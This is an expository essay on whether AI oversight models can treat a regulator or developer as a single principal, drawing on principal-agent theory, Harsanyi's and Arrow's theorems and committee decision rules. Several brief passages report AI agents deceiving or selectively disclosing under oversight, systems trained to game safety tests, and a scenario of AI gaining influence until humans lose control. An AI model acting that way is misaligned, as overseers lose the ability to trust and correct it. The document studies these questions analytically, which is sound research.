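# Treating a government agency or developer as a unitary principal in models of AI oversight

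## Principals, agents and the assumption of a single overseer

Models of AI oversight usually represent the overseer, whether a government agency or an AI company, as a unitary principal, meaning a single decision-maker with one consistent goal and one set of beliefs. In economics and law, a principal is a person or body that has someone else, the agent, act on its behalf and tries to steer what the agent does. Real agencies and companies consist of units (offices, teams, boards) that want different things, believe different things and hold different powers. Leaving these units out of a model is sometimes harmless, but sometimes leads to wrong predictions about how a regulator will act, how a developer will respond or what an AI system will end up doing.

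In an imaginary case, a government agency licenses advanced AI systems. Its safety unit wants few serious incidents, while its industry-growth unit wants a strong domestic AI sector and quick decisions. The agency oversees one developer, which has a safety team that tests models before release, a research team that wants computing time for the next model, and a product team with launch dates to meet. The developer sells an AI system that does office work for customers. A typical model of oversight would treat the agency, the developer and the AI system as three single actors with no internal parts.

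### The principal-agent model

Any two of those boxes are related by delegation. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006), a chapter on why states hand tasks to international organisations, defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority that lets an agent act for a principal. The principal must be able both to grant the authority and to withdraw it. On this definition, the US Congress is the president's principal for designing environmental regulations if it authorises the president to design them and can later withdraw that authority. The power to impeach the president does not alone make Congress the president's principal.

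Delegation is difficult because the agent may have different goals from the principal and usually knows more. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, describes the forms this gap in knowledge takes. Under hidden action, or moral hazard, the principal cannot see whether the agent serves her faithfully. For example, the agency cannot watch how hard the developer's staff look for dangerous behaviour. Under hidden information, or adverse selection, the principal cannot fully judge the agent before the deal. A developer applying for a licence, for instance, knows far more than the agency about what its model can do. Under non-verifiability, the principal can see what happened but cannot prove it to a court.

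On LaCroix's account of the economic theory, conflicting goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for problems between a principal and an agent. If the agency knew everything the developer knew, it could in theory write terms that made careful testing the developer's best choice, however much the developer cared about revenue. And if the two had different information, a developer that fully shared the agency's goals could still do something the agency did not want.

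A principal's two main tools are monitoring the agent's behaviour and tying rewards to measurable results. According to TheoryHub's *Agency Theory*, an online reference work, the choice between them depends on how easily the principal can observe the behaviour, how noisy the results are and who bears the risk.

In the textbook model of rewards, the developer chooses an amount of testing effort e, which costs it e²/2. The agency cannot see e, but it sees a score x, equal to e plus random noise with variance σ². It gives the developer a reward of a + bx, which might be money, faster approval or lighter inspection. The incentive strength b is how much the reward changes when the score changes by one unit. A small increase in effort raises the developer's reward by b per unit and its cost by e per unit, so the developer chooses e = b.

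A stronger incentive therefore leads to more testing. It also exposes the developer to more risk from bad luck in the score, which the agency has to make up for through the fixed part a. If the noise is normally distributed, the developer has a constant dislike of risk r, and the agency values a unit of testing at v, the best incentive strength is b = v/(1 + rσ²). With v = 1 and no noise, the agency sets b = 1. If noise raises rσ² to 1, it sets b = ½ and gets half as much testing.

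Some loss remains whatever the principal does. Hawkins and colleagues count as agency losses both the agent's unwanted behaviour and the resources that the principal spends on contracting and control. The unwanted behaviour may be shirking, where the agent does too little, or slippage, where it pulls policy towards its own preferences. How much of either is possible depends on the agent's discretion, meaning the range of actions it can take without anyone reversing or punishing them. (Hawkins and colleagues call that range autonomy. They keep the word discretion for leeway that the principal grants on purpose, as when a commander orders a lieutenant to take a hill and leaves the tactics open.)

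### The oversight chain

An AI system is the last to receive authority in a chain of delegation, and each step has its own grant of authority and its own way to revoke it.

| Principal | Agent | What the principal hands over | How it can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Legislature | Power to make law | Vote members out |
| Legislature | Regulator | Legal powers and a budget | Change the statute, cut the budget |
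| Regulator | Developer | Permission to build or sell | Fine, suspend, revoke the licence |
| Developer | AI system | Tasks, tools and access | Retrain, restrict, switch off |

The developer is both the regulator's agent and the AI system's principal, so the incentives it faces from the regulator shape what it asks of the system. If the regulator rewards a high score on a safety test, the developer has a reason to train its system to do well on that test, whether or not the system becomes safer in use. The regulator also learns about the system largely through the developer, who may not understand it well either.

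The upper links in the chain fit the strict definition of delegation well. Voters grant authority to legislators and can remove them, and legislators or executives do the same with officials. The link between regulator and developer fits less well. A developer acts primarily for its owners and customers, and a regulator that can only issue fines has granted it no authority to revoke. A regulator that issues licences comes closer to delegating, because it grants a permission it can withdraw.

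Many economists avoid the difficulty by defining a principal more broadly, as anyone who can change an agent's incentives. Hawkins and colleagues reject that definition because it would make nearly any strategic interaction a case of delegation, usually in both directions. Models of AI regulation arguably still need the broader definition, but the number of principals then depends on where the modeller stops counting. A legislator's only principals are voters under the strict definition, while the broad one adds party officials and campaign contributors.

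The assumption that an agent has its own goals needs adjusting when the agent is the AI system at the bottom of the chain. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, keep the language of delegation but drop the assumption that the agent has interests which the principal must align through incentives. They refer instead to misalignment and behavioural drift, since the system may have inherited or developed dispositions that diverge from what its principal set. LaCroix similarly holds that an AI system has only the values that people program into it, and attributes the problem to the impossibility of specifying an objective completely. *Multi-agent systems should be treated as principal-agent problems* (2026) stays closer to the original economic model, citing evidence that agents built on language models may act strategically when objectives conflict,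 including by selective disclosure and deception under oversight.

This disagreement changes little about the structure of the model, because in every account the system can depart from what the developer wants, and the developer cannot fully see when or why. The disagreement matters more for remedies. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that financial rewards would alter how an AI agent pursues its goals, or that monitoring designed for people can keep up with its speed and scale. He also finds it unclear how anyone would fine an AI agent or impose a social sanction on it.

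### Collective and multiple principals

A unitary principal has one set of beliefs about how likely each outcome is and one utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. An observer can describe its choices as maximizing the expected value of that number.

In a collective principal, several units must agree on one joint decision or contract before it reaches the agent. If the statute requires both the safety unit and the industry-growth unit to sign every AI licence, the developer receives one licence with one set of conditions. Those conditions depend on what each unit wants and on the decision rule, which is the procedure that turns the units' views into a decision. The rule here is unanimity, but it could be a majority vote or approval by any one unit.

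When an agent has multiple principals, which economists call common agency, each unit or body separately rewards, punishes or instructs it. Suppose the units and their aims stay the same, but the safety unit can now suspend an AI system on its own authority, while the industry-growth unit gives grants of public computing time to developers who release quickly. The developer then faces two sets of incentives that nobody has had to make consistent.

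Mistaking a collective principal for a single one can lead observers to blame the agent for the wrong thing. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, gives an example from outside AI. Before the 2003 Iraq war, the United States wanted the UN weapons inspectors to report that Iraq was in material breach of earlier resolutions, but it had very little influence over their conduct or their reports. Some analysts concluded that the inspectors were incompetent, biased or corrupt agents. Tierney argues that these analysts had misidentified the principal. The inspectors answered to the Security Council, which acts only when at least nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members votes against. They could therefore resist one member, even the most powerful, without failing their principal.

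Hawkins and colleagues, including Tierney, had given a different account two years earlier. They wrote that the inspectors had little autonomy because the United States and other Council members constantly pressed them for specific results. The two accounts may be compatible, because pressure is not the same as control, but a single case cannot show how far formal voting rules outweigh informal influence. Tierney says that one case study cannot prove that such rules always work.

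### Three models with one overseer

Work on AI assumes a single overseer in several forms. The most explicit is the model of financial regulation in *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021), in which a lender builds an algorithm to score loan applicants and a regulator oversees it. The lender's utility from a scoring rule f is L(f) and the regulator's is R(f). These differ because, for instance, the regulator cares more about fairness. The regulator limits which rules are permitted, and the lender, after seeing the training data, picks the permitted f with the highest L(f). The problem is hard because f is too complex for the regulator to read, so the regulator sees only an "explanation", a simple linear summary of f in terms of a few key variables.

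A regulator could allow only scoring rules simple enough to read in full. Blattner and colleagues show that this policy can be best only when the regulator's ideal rule is easier to describe than the difference between that rule and the one the lender prefers. Otherwise the regulator does better to permit complex rules and put limits on their explanations. The choice of variables in an explanation also matters. Many available tools select the variables that best summarise the rule's average behaviour, whereas a targeted tool selects those most likely to reveal the conflict between lender and regulator.

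They tested this on credit bureau data, using a scoring model trained on more than 200,000 borrowers with over 500 features. An unconstrained lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Limits based on the average-behaviour explanation cut the gap to 0.9 points, and limits based on the targeted explanation cut it to nearly zero. Forcing the lender to use a very simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made its default predictions considerably less accurate.

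Blattner and colleagues give the regulator one goal at a time, first fairness between groups and then a credit score that performs well in a bad economy. Each goal requires a different targeted explanation. An agency with both goals would have to divide the explanation's handful of variables between them. If it had already settled how much fairness is worth in terms of risk, the modeller could write down a single R that weighs both, and the analysis would still hold. If its fairness and financial-stability offices still disagreed about which variables to choose, the model could not predict which ones the agency would ask to see.

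Assistance games assume a single overseer one link further down, in the relationship between a human and an AI system. In LaCroix's description, the two cooperate but may have different information about the world, and the system has to infer the human's preferences from limited signals. Formally, the human has a hidden reward function, and the system acts while uncertain about it. With one human, every choice or correction is evidence about the same function. Versions with several humans exist, but they lack this simplification. The inference can go wrong when the human in the model stands for a whole developer. If the product team rewards quick answers and the safety team marks the same answers as reckless, a system designed for one human may treat the disagreement as noise or settle on a compromise that neither team wants.

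Baum and colleagues take more care than most to say where the assumption stops holding. They study oversight of AI agents that act too fast and too often for anyone to approve each step. In their example, a research-group lead has an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. Over a week the secretary declines many meetings, each for a reason that makes sense in isolation, but the refusals fall mostly on students seeking supervision, a pattern the lead would reject if she saw it. They propose that she write down in advance a "normative agenda" of purposes, limits, considerations and conditions for handing control back to her, then inspect what the system did and revise the agenda. They also hold her answerable for harm within the scope of her role. She owes those affected an explanation even when she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions.

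The account covers only deployments with a single individual as principal. It excludes those where several people share oversight and those where the principal is an institution. According to the paper, the machinery of supervision does not require a single principal, but the analysis of who must answer for the results is hard to extend to these other cases. The agenda binds the research lead because it records the commitments of roles she occupies, and she answers for the results because the precautions were hers to take. If a safety team, a research team and a product team share the agenda, it is no longer obvious whose commitments it records.

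Even the single person in the account can have conflicting obligations. Her duty to a student may conflict with her duty to a funder, and her employer's rules may dictate parts of the agenda. But she can settle these conflicts in her own mind. The licensing agency and the developer are institutions in which several people make decisions, and the account as it stands does not cover institutions.

### How much the theory can establish about AI risk

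Principal-agent theory may also reveal little about advanced AI even when there is only one principal. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a scenario in which AI systems gradually gain influence until people lose control. The economist Robin Hanson objected, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, that this fear does not fit the large literature on agency failures, in which agents typically extract only modest "agency rents", the gains above the minimum payment that would secure their services. Stuart Armstrong replied, in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, that Hanson's argument relies on institutions or rivals being able to stop AI systems from abusing their position.

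Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, concluded that the literature offers little evidence either way about AI risk. Christiano's scenario does not need unusually large rents. Its worst losses come later, when AI systems use the influence they have accumulated, and principal-agent models do not cover what agents do with their gains. Nearly all the models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out the catastrophic surprise that people worry about in sudden accidents. Carlier and Davidson looked for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and consulted contract theorists, but found only two papers. They still thought that new models could help to estimate how large the rents of AI agents might be.

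They do not list a divided principal among the difficulties, but they do point out that a small change of assumptions can reverse results in this field. The number of principals is one of those assumptions. A result derived for one overseer therefore needs a new argument before it applies to an agency with two units, and that argument will not always be available.

### What the assumption buys

Assuming a single overseer is still defensible. In the testing example, the agency's policy depended on three numbers: the value of testing, the developer's dislike of risk and the noise in the score. If the modeller replaces the agency with its two units, the model must specify each unit's value of testing and beliefs about the noise, a decision rule and a list of what each unit can do alone. These quantities are hard to measure, and with enough of them a model can fit almost any behaviour after the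 fact. The simple version predicts that noisier tests lead to weaker incentives, and evidence could show that prediction to be false.

Assuming a single principal also gives "misaligned" a definite meaning. An AI system is misaligned to the extent that its conduct scores lower on the principal's utility function than the best conduct available to it. With two principals, one must specify whose utility function is being used. LaCroix argues that misalignment is always relative to some principal or set of principals, and that a model can be well aligned for one and badly aligned for another. For example, an AI office assistant that finishes tasks without asking permission may please the product team but worry the safety team. LaCroix calls complete alignment for all relevant principals at once an incoherent idea for sufficiently complex systems.

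He also hypothesizes that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more varied people, partly because conflicts among principals multiply. He presents this as a structural claim, not a theorem, and supports it mostly with examples. One is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which has a narrow target and few people with a direct stake in how it behaves. On this view, a single principal is a much safer assumption for AlphaFold than for a general-purpose assistant.

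LaCroix's point does not by itself defeat the unitary model, because someone using the model can reply that the system is aligned or misaligned relative to the agency. But this reply assumes that the agency has a goal. Its safety unit and its industry-growth unit have different goals, so the model's user must also show that the decisions they reach together fit a single goal.

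## When a group's decisions can be described by one goal

A group acts exactly like one decision-maker if a single utility function and a single set of probabilities reproduce all its choices. No member has to hold that utility function. For example, an agency's safety unit and industry-growth unit could disagree over every licence, and the agency could still make every licence decision as one person with moderate goals would. A model that assigned those goals to the agency would then predict all these decisions correctly.

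A group's decisions can be described by one goal when both units have the same preferences, because any decision rule that follows their unanimous wishes produces the choice that either would have made alone. (Their utility numbers can still differ, since multiplying a utility function by a positive constant or adding a constant to it changes no choice.) One goal is also enough when one person decides. If an agency head can overrule both units without any loss to herself, the agency's goal is her goal, and the units affect its decisions only through what they tell her and which options they bring to her.

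Neither condition has to hold for every decision. The units may agree completely about an AI system that leaks customers' files but disagree about one that merely makes mistakes. A unitary model could then describe emergency decisions exactly but be wrong about routine licensing.

### Fixed weights on each unit's utility

Units with different goals can also add up to one decision-maker, under conditions that the economist John Harsanyi set out in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, present his theorem as an argument about ethics, with the good of individuals as the input and moral value as the output. The same mathematics applies to units and an agency. It needs four premises:

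- Each unit ranks risky prospects by their expected utility.
- The agency as a whole also ranks risky prospects by expected utility, using some function of its own.
- The units and the agency all use the same probabilities.
- If every unit is indifferent between two prospects, the agency is indifferent too. This is the Pareto condition. A stronger version adds that the agency prefers a prospect if at least one unit thinks it better and none thinks it worse.

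It follows that the agency's utility is a weighted sum of the units' utilities, plus a constant. Coulhon and Mongin (1989) point out that Harsanyi's original proof of this result was faulty, and they give a valid one.

The argument is short enough to follow on the licensing agency. Put each unit's utility on a scale from 0, for its worst possible outcome, to 1, for its best. Let W(s, g) be the agency's utility when the safety unit gets s and the growth unit gets g, with W(0, 0) = 0 and W(1, 1) = 1. Now imagine two gambles on a fair coin. In the joint gamble, heads brings the outcome (s, g) and tails brings (0, 0), so the units do well or badly together. In the split gamble, heads brings (s, 0) and tails brings (0, g), so only one of them does well. The safety unit expects s/2 from either gamble and the growth unit expects g/2. Both are indifferent, so the agency must be indifferent as well:

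½W(s, g) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(s, 0) + ½W(0, g)

Since W(0, 0) is zero, W(s, g) = W(s, 0) + W(0, g). The safety unit is also indifferent between getting s for certain and a gamble that gives it 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise. The growth unit does not mind which of these happens if it gets 0 either way. By the Pareto condition again, W(s, 0) = s × W(1, 0), and the same steps give W(0, g) = g × W(0, 1). The numbers W(1, 0) and W(0, 1) add up to 1, so call them w and 1 − w:

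W(s, g) = ws + (1 − w)g

This version assumes that one unit can get its best outcome while the other gets its worst. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain how to extend it to larger groups and to cases with no best or worst outcome.

Suppose the agency can allow a full release, restrict the release to a few customers, or delay it. The units might value these options as follows.

| Option | Safety unit | Growth unit | Agency, if w = ½ |
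|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Restricted release | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Delay | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, the agency chooses the restricted release, which is neither unit's first choice. It would choose the full release if w were below about 0.44 and delay if w were above about 0.67. An observer who knew the units' utilities could therefore estimate each unit's weight from a few of the agency's decisions, then use those weights to predict its other decisions.

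The prediction works only if the weights stay fixed. According to *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), a paper on setting objectives for AI systems, Harsanyi's result requires the same weights in every state of the world. Each unit's influence within an agency tends to change with events. If a scandal raises the safety unit's weight from 0.4 to 0.7, the agency will delay a system in June that it would have released in March, even though neither unit has changed its view of either outcome. A unitary model fitted to the March decisions would wrongly predict that the agency would release the system in June.

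The same paper points out that the theorem fails when members use their own subjective probabilities. AI oversight probably violates the premise of shared probabilities more often than any other.

Philosophers have also disputed the other premises. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that some critics accept the Pareto condition for certain outcomes but not for risky prospects. Others reject the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third leave their order unchanged. A concern for fairness can violate that axiom. Suppose two developers have equally good claims to the last slot in a public testing facility. The agency might prefer tossing a coin to giving the slot directly to either developer. No weighted sum can represent this preference, because the value of the toss would be the average of two equal numbers.

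For a modeller, Harsanyi's most important premise is that the group already has consistent preferences over risky prospects. He works out what form those preferences must take, but does not show that any particular way of making decisions produces them. An agency that scored every application on a written form with fixed weights would come close to having such preferences. Many agencies and companies instead vote or require several signatures.

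### Majority rule and the median member

Majority voting can also produce a single goal. In a hypothetical example, the developer's three teams vote on how many weeks to test a new model before release. The product team wants 4 weeks, the research team 8 and the safety team 24. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning each team has one favourite number and likes an option less the further it is from that number in a given direction.

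Eight weeks then beats every alternative, because the research and safety teams vote for it over anything shorter, and the research and product teams vote for it over anything longer. In the 1940s, the economist Duncan Black proved that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences over options along one dimension, the median voter's favourite defeats every other option.

The company behaves differently from one that weighs utilities. Suppose each team's loss grows with the square of the distance from its favourite and all three teams have equal weight. Maximising the weighted sum of utilities would give the average of the favourites, 12 weeks. If the safety team came to want 48 weeks, the average would rise to 20, while majority rule would still give 8. Under majority rule, a team whose favourite is already above the median can become much more alarmed without changing the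 company's choice. If the research team's favourite moved to 10 weeks, the company's choice would also move to 10.

The median member determines the winning option but may not determine the group's whole ranking. If every team minds a week too many as much as a week too few, the majority agrees with the research team about every pair of options. Otherwise, the majority may disagree with it about some pairs. The research team might prefer 2 weeks to 10 because long tests hold up its next training run, while the product team prefers 10 weeks to 2 because it fears a recall. The product and safety teams then form a majority for 10. This matters if outside events rule out the company's first choice. The result also applies only to options with certain outcomes. When the options are gambles, preferences may stop being single-peaked, and a majority may outvote the median member.

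### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majority rule can also fail to produce any goal at all. Suppose the same teams choose between full release, restricted release and delay, with these rankings:

| Team | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Full release | Restricted release | Delay |
| Safety | Restricted release | Delay | Full release |
| Research | Delay | Full release | Restricted release |

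The safety team wants to release the model to a few closely watched customers to gather evidence, and would rather wait than release it to everyone. The research team wants more time to improve the model. If the company releases it anyway, the researchers prefer a full release, because their staff would have to run the access controls for a restricted one.

Each ranking is reasonable, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Product and research prefer full release to restricted release, product and safety prefer restricted release to delay, and safety and research prefer delay to full release. No utility function can represent these votes, because it would have to give each option a higher number than itself.

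The outcome now depends on the order of voting. If the company first votes between full release and restricted release, then between the winner and delay, it chooses delay. If it starts with restricted release against delay, it ends with full release. If it starts with delay against full release, it ends with restricted release. Whoever wrote the agenda determined the result, though an observer might attribute it to the company's appetite for risk.

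The cycle arises because the research team ranks the middle option last. Putting a different option in the middle would not help, because each of the three is some team's last choice. If three members ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%, would produce a cycle. Real teams do not rank options at random, and a shared sense of which options are more cautious makes cycles rarer. Adding a second dimension, such as how much to publish about the test results, makes them easier to produce.

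Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, rules out a general fix. It covers any rule that turns members' rankings of three or more options, whatever those rankings are, into a complete group ranking without cycles. If such a rule ranks one option above another whenever every member does, and ranks any two options based only on how the members rank those two, then one member must be a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

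Arrow's theorem shows that the problem is not limited to majority voting. A points system would avoid cycles, but moving restricted release up or down one team's list could change how the company ranks full release against delay. The theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, so it does not show that any particular agency or company is incoherent. If a group's members always have single-peaked preferences, the combinations that cause the problem never arise.

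Arrow's theorem also leaves out information that Harsanyi's uses. Mongin and Pivato (2018) observe that, on the natural reading of Arrow's set-up, everyone is certain about what the options are and agrees on their description. Harsanyi's members face risk, and their choices between gambles reveal how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. A single group goal also requires weights that fix how much the safety unit's utility counts relative to the growth unit's. Harsanyi's theorem includes such weights, but their source is not part of the theorem.

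*Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) offers a further reason why Arrow's theorem need not worry a modeller. Arrow asked whether any rule could satisfy a list of attractive conditions, while the paper aims only to describe how an organisation behaves under the rule it has, even if that rule is unattractive. This is a fair reply for decisions that approve or reject one proposal at a time, but it does not help with the three teams above, because their votes do not yield a utility function.

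### Recovering a goal from approval decisions

Csaszar and Eklund start from the common complaint that research on business strategy treats a firm as one actor while acknowledging that it is a coalition. Marketing researchers who study families and purchasing committees had usually assumed that a group's utility is the average of its members' utilities. Csaszar and Eklund instead derive the group's utility from its decision rule. They turn each member's utility into a probability of approving a proposal, combine the probabilities according to the rule, and look for the utility function that would make a single person approve proposals as often as the group does.

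Take a proposal with outcome x, which might be the net benefit of granting a licence. Member A's utility from approving it is u_A(x) plus a random error, because people judge imperfectly. Rejection has a value of zero, so A approves when the total is above zero. If the errors follow the logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal but easier to handle, A approves with probability

s_A = 1/(1 + e^(−u_A))

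A utility of 0 means a 50% chance of approval, and a utility of 2 means 88%. The same formula gives s_B for member B.

Suppose the rule is unanimity. If the two members' errors are independent, the group approves with probability s_A × s_B. A single person with utility u would approve with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Setting these equal and turning both sides upside down gives

1 + e^(−u) = (1 + e^(−u_A))(1 + e^(−u_B))

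Multiplying out the right-hand side and solving for u gives

u = −ln(e^(−u_A) + e^(−u_B) + e^(−(u_A + u_B)))

The smallest of the three numbers u_A, u_B and u_A + u_B dominates this expression, so the group's utility is close to that number. It is always lower, but by at most ln 3, or about 1.1. When both members like a proposal, the group values it roughly as much as the less enthusiastic member does. When both dislike it, u_A + u_B is the smallest of the three, so the group dislikes the proposal more than either member does.

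If any one member's approval is enough, a rule economists call polyarchy, the same steps give roughly the largest of the three numbers. The group is then about as keen as its keener member, or keener than either if both are in favour.

Csaszar and Eklund illustrate the effect on risk with two members whose utilities are u_A = 5 + x and u_B = −5 + 3x. A could be the industry-growth unit, which will usually accept anything better than a loss of 5, and B the safety unit, which wants a gain of at least 1.67. The group considers a bet that either wins or loses 10. Each row of the table gives the utility of losing, the utility of winning, and the chance of winning at which expected utility is zero.

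| Decision-maker | Lose 10 | Win 10 | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | −5 | 15 | 25% |
| Member B | −35 | 25 | 58% |
| Both must approve | −40 | 15 | 73% |
| Either may approve | −5 | 40 | 11% |

If p is the chance of winning, the unanimity group's expected utility is 15p − 40(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 73%. When either member may approve the bet, the group's expected utility is 40p − 5(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 11%. At even odds, the unanimity group treats the bet like a certain loss of 2.5, while the other group treats it like a certain gain of 4.4. Each group is more extreme than either of its members.

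More members make these tendencies stronger. Even in the simple case of identical preferences, members who judge separately and make mistakes do not act as one of them would alone. If five reviewers judge a sound proposal separately and each has a 90% chance of approving it, all five will approve it only 59% of the time.

Members with opposite wishes produce a different pattern. Csaszar and Eklund let one member's utility rise with x (1 + x) and the other's fall (−1 − 0.5x). Their example is an academic department that is hiring, where one faction wants theorists and the other wants empiricists. Under unanimity, the department is most likely to accept candidates near the middle, but it accepts even them only about 20% of the time. If either faction may hire alone, candidates near the middle are the least likely to be accepted. On this model, an agency that required unanimity, with one unit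 wanting looser licence conditions and another wanting stricter ones, would issue very few licences, and those would have moderate conditions. A unitary model could capture this by giving the agency a preference for moderate conditions, although no unit has that preference.

### How a divided principal sets incentives

Csaszar and Eklund put these recovered utility functions into a principal-agent model like the testing example in the previous section, where the agent receives a fixed payment plus a share of a noisy output. The principal evaluates its net income using the utility function of a group that must approve unanimously, a group in which either member can approve, or a risk-neutral person.

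The principal that requires unanimity offers the highest fixed payment and the strongest incentive, and it gets the most effort. It pays more because low output hurts it especially badly. The principal that lets either member approve pays less and accepts more bad results.

Any cautious principal behaves similarly. In the testing example, the agency did not mind risk, and with v = 1 its best incentive strength was 1/(1 + rσ²). If the agency also bears the noise in the results and dislikes risk to degree k, its best incentive strength becomes (1 + kσ²)/(1 + rσ² + kσ²). When rσ² is 1, this is ½ for an agency that does not mind risk and ⅔ for one with kσ² equal to 1. The cautious agency chooses a stronger incentive because it shifts some of the agency's risk to the developer. If requiring two signatures makes an agency more cautious, the agency should tie rewards and penalties more tightly to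 measured results. The developer would then have more reason both to test and to work on the score.

They find a similar effect in a model of two competing firms that choose how much to produce under uncertain demand. Output is highest when both firms let any one member approve, and lower when both require unanimity. Profits follow the opposite pattern, but competition could still push firms towards the looser rule. If AI developers behave similarly, their internal sign-off procedures would affect how fast the whole industry releases products.

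### Limits of the recovered utility function

The recovered function describes how often the group approves an outcome x that is certain apart from errors of judgement. Csaszar and Eklund's risk results depend on treating the curvature of that function as the group's attitude to gambles. A person's utility function can describe how they value both certain outcomes and gambles, but a committee's need not, because the committee might vote on the gamble itself.

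Suppose the chance of winning is 65%. The bet is then worth 8 to A and 4 to B, and if they voted on it, the probability that both would approve is about 98%. The recovered unanimity function values the same bet at −4.25, which implies an approval probability of about 1.4%. Csaszar and Eklund do not make this comparison, but it follows from their numbers. When members vote on the bet itself, unanimous approval requires a chance of winning of roughly 58%, the threshold for B alone, and approval by either member requires roughly 25%, the threshold for A alone. The decision rule still matters, but much less than the gap between 73% and 11% suggests.

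Harsanyi's theorem explains the conflict. If a group's members share probabilities and the group maximizes the expected value of anything other than a weighted sum of their utilities, it must sometimes violate the Pareto condition. Here, it turns down a bet that both members want. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about combining people's wishes into a goal for an AI system, uses the theorem to argue against adding terms, such as a preference for equality, to that goal. A modeller who only wants to describe an agency can accept a group that ignores its members' unanimous wishes, but needs evidence that the agency behaves this way.

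The principal-agent result has the same weakness. Both members' utilities are linear in x, so both are risk-neutral and rank contracts by expected net income. If they chose between contracts directly, they would agree on the one a risk-neutral principal would choose. The extra caution appears only if the agency treats each possible result as its two units would judge it separately afterwards. That might describe officials who draft contracts expecting a later review by both units, but not two units that compare the contracts together.

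Correlated errors also change the numbers. Csaszar and Eklund assume that errors are independent and say that relaxing this assumption is straightforward but changes the algebra. If the safety unit and the growth unit both rely on the developer's own test report, a misleading report will mislead both, so requiring both to approve prevents fewer mistakes. If their errors are identical, the sum drops out of the formula and the group's utility under unanimity is the smaller of the two members' utilities. The chance of winning that the group needs then falls from 73% to 70% under unanimity and rises from 11% to 17% under approval by either member.

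Members may also vote differently because of the rule. A reviewer who knows that a colleague can still block a proposal may approve more readily, and one whose approval is final may take more care. If two members each approve a proposal half the time, both approve it 25% of the time, so a unanimity rule passes it 25% of the time. If the rule leads each of them to approve 71% of the time, it passes about 50% of the time. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) predicts that the rule's direct effect and this change in votes cancel out when members know the rule in advance and have incentives to get the best result for the group. Units with conflicting goals do not fully meet these conditions, so the rule probably still has some effect, but a model that ignores the change in votes will tend to exaggerate it.

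The evidence so far is not enough to establish how large the effect is. In 2012, Csaszar tested older predictions about approval rules on mutual fund data. He and Eklund propose testing the recovered utility functions in a laboratory experiment that would measure the members' utilities and check whether the group's choices match. They also note that if the members' utilities are tiny compared with their errors, both rules approve bets almost at random.

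The method also takes the members' utilities and the decision rule as given, so it cannot show what happens when a unit learns from an incident or gains a new power. One could recalculate the group's utility after each change, and Csaszar and Eklund similarly suggest treating an AI reviewer as one more member. A developer would become more cautious if every launch required the AI reviewer's approval, and less cautious if the reviewer could approve launches alone. But having to recalculate the group's goal after every change removes much of the convenience of using a single goal.

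Finally, every proposal in the model has the same fallback, with a value of zero. This suits an agency deciding whether to grant a new licence, but it is less suitable when the agency is deciding whether to replace existing rules, because the fallback is then whatever it decided last time.

### Groups with vetoes

A group in which every member can veto a change may have no complete ranking of its options. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, makes this argument with a two-member committee that orders pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and any change needs both votes, so the committee keeps whichever topping it already has.

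The licensing agency could easily be such a committee. Suppose its growth unit prefers quick approval, its safety unit prefers long testing, and both must agree to any change in the rules. Whichever rule is already in force will stay, because the unit that prefers it will block the change. Two agencies with the same units, aims and statute could therefore run opposite rules for years only because they started with different ones.

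Giving both rules the same utility would not describe this agency's choices. An indifferent agency would accept a small bribe to switch, and this one would refuse the bribe whichever rule it started with. A third option shows the problem more clearly. Suppose that both units would prefer quick approval with a shared database of incidents to quick approval alone. The agency would then add the database to quick approval, but it would still refuse to move between long testing and either version of quick approval. If refusing to move meant equal utility, long testing would have the same utility as both versions, so the two versions would have the same utility as each other, which contradicts the agency's preference for the one with the database.

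Wentworth notes that one can still assign numbers to the options that are consistent with every move such a group makes. But several sets of numbers fit equally well, and long testing scores higher than quick approval in some and lower in others. A modeller who picks one set will get a definite prediction about which rule the agency prefers, but the agency's behaviour doesn't support that prediction.

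A group with cyclic majority preferences can waste resources by spending some on each step around the cycle. A committee with vetoes avoids this kind of irrationality, even when it refuses to move, because it accepts only changes that leave no member worse off. Conversely, Wentworth argues that any set of preferences without cycles over finitely many options matches the behaviour of some committee with vetoes, though the committee may need many members.

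Formal unanimity is not required either. A commenter on the post suggested counting only the members who can block a given decision. An agency without a written veto may behave like a veto committee if its safety unit can delay a file indefinitely.

Wentworth himself co-wrote the main reply. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that members with vetoes have a reason to trade them away, and that the group becomes a single utility maximizer when they do. Its example again involves pizza, but the same utilities fit the agency's three rules.

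| Rule | Safety unit | Growth unit |
|---|---|---|
| Quick approval | 1 | 2 |
| Quick approval with database | 2 | 3 |
| Long testing | 3 | 1 |

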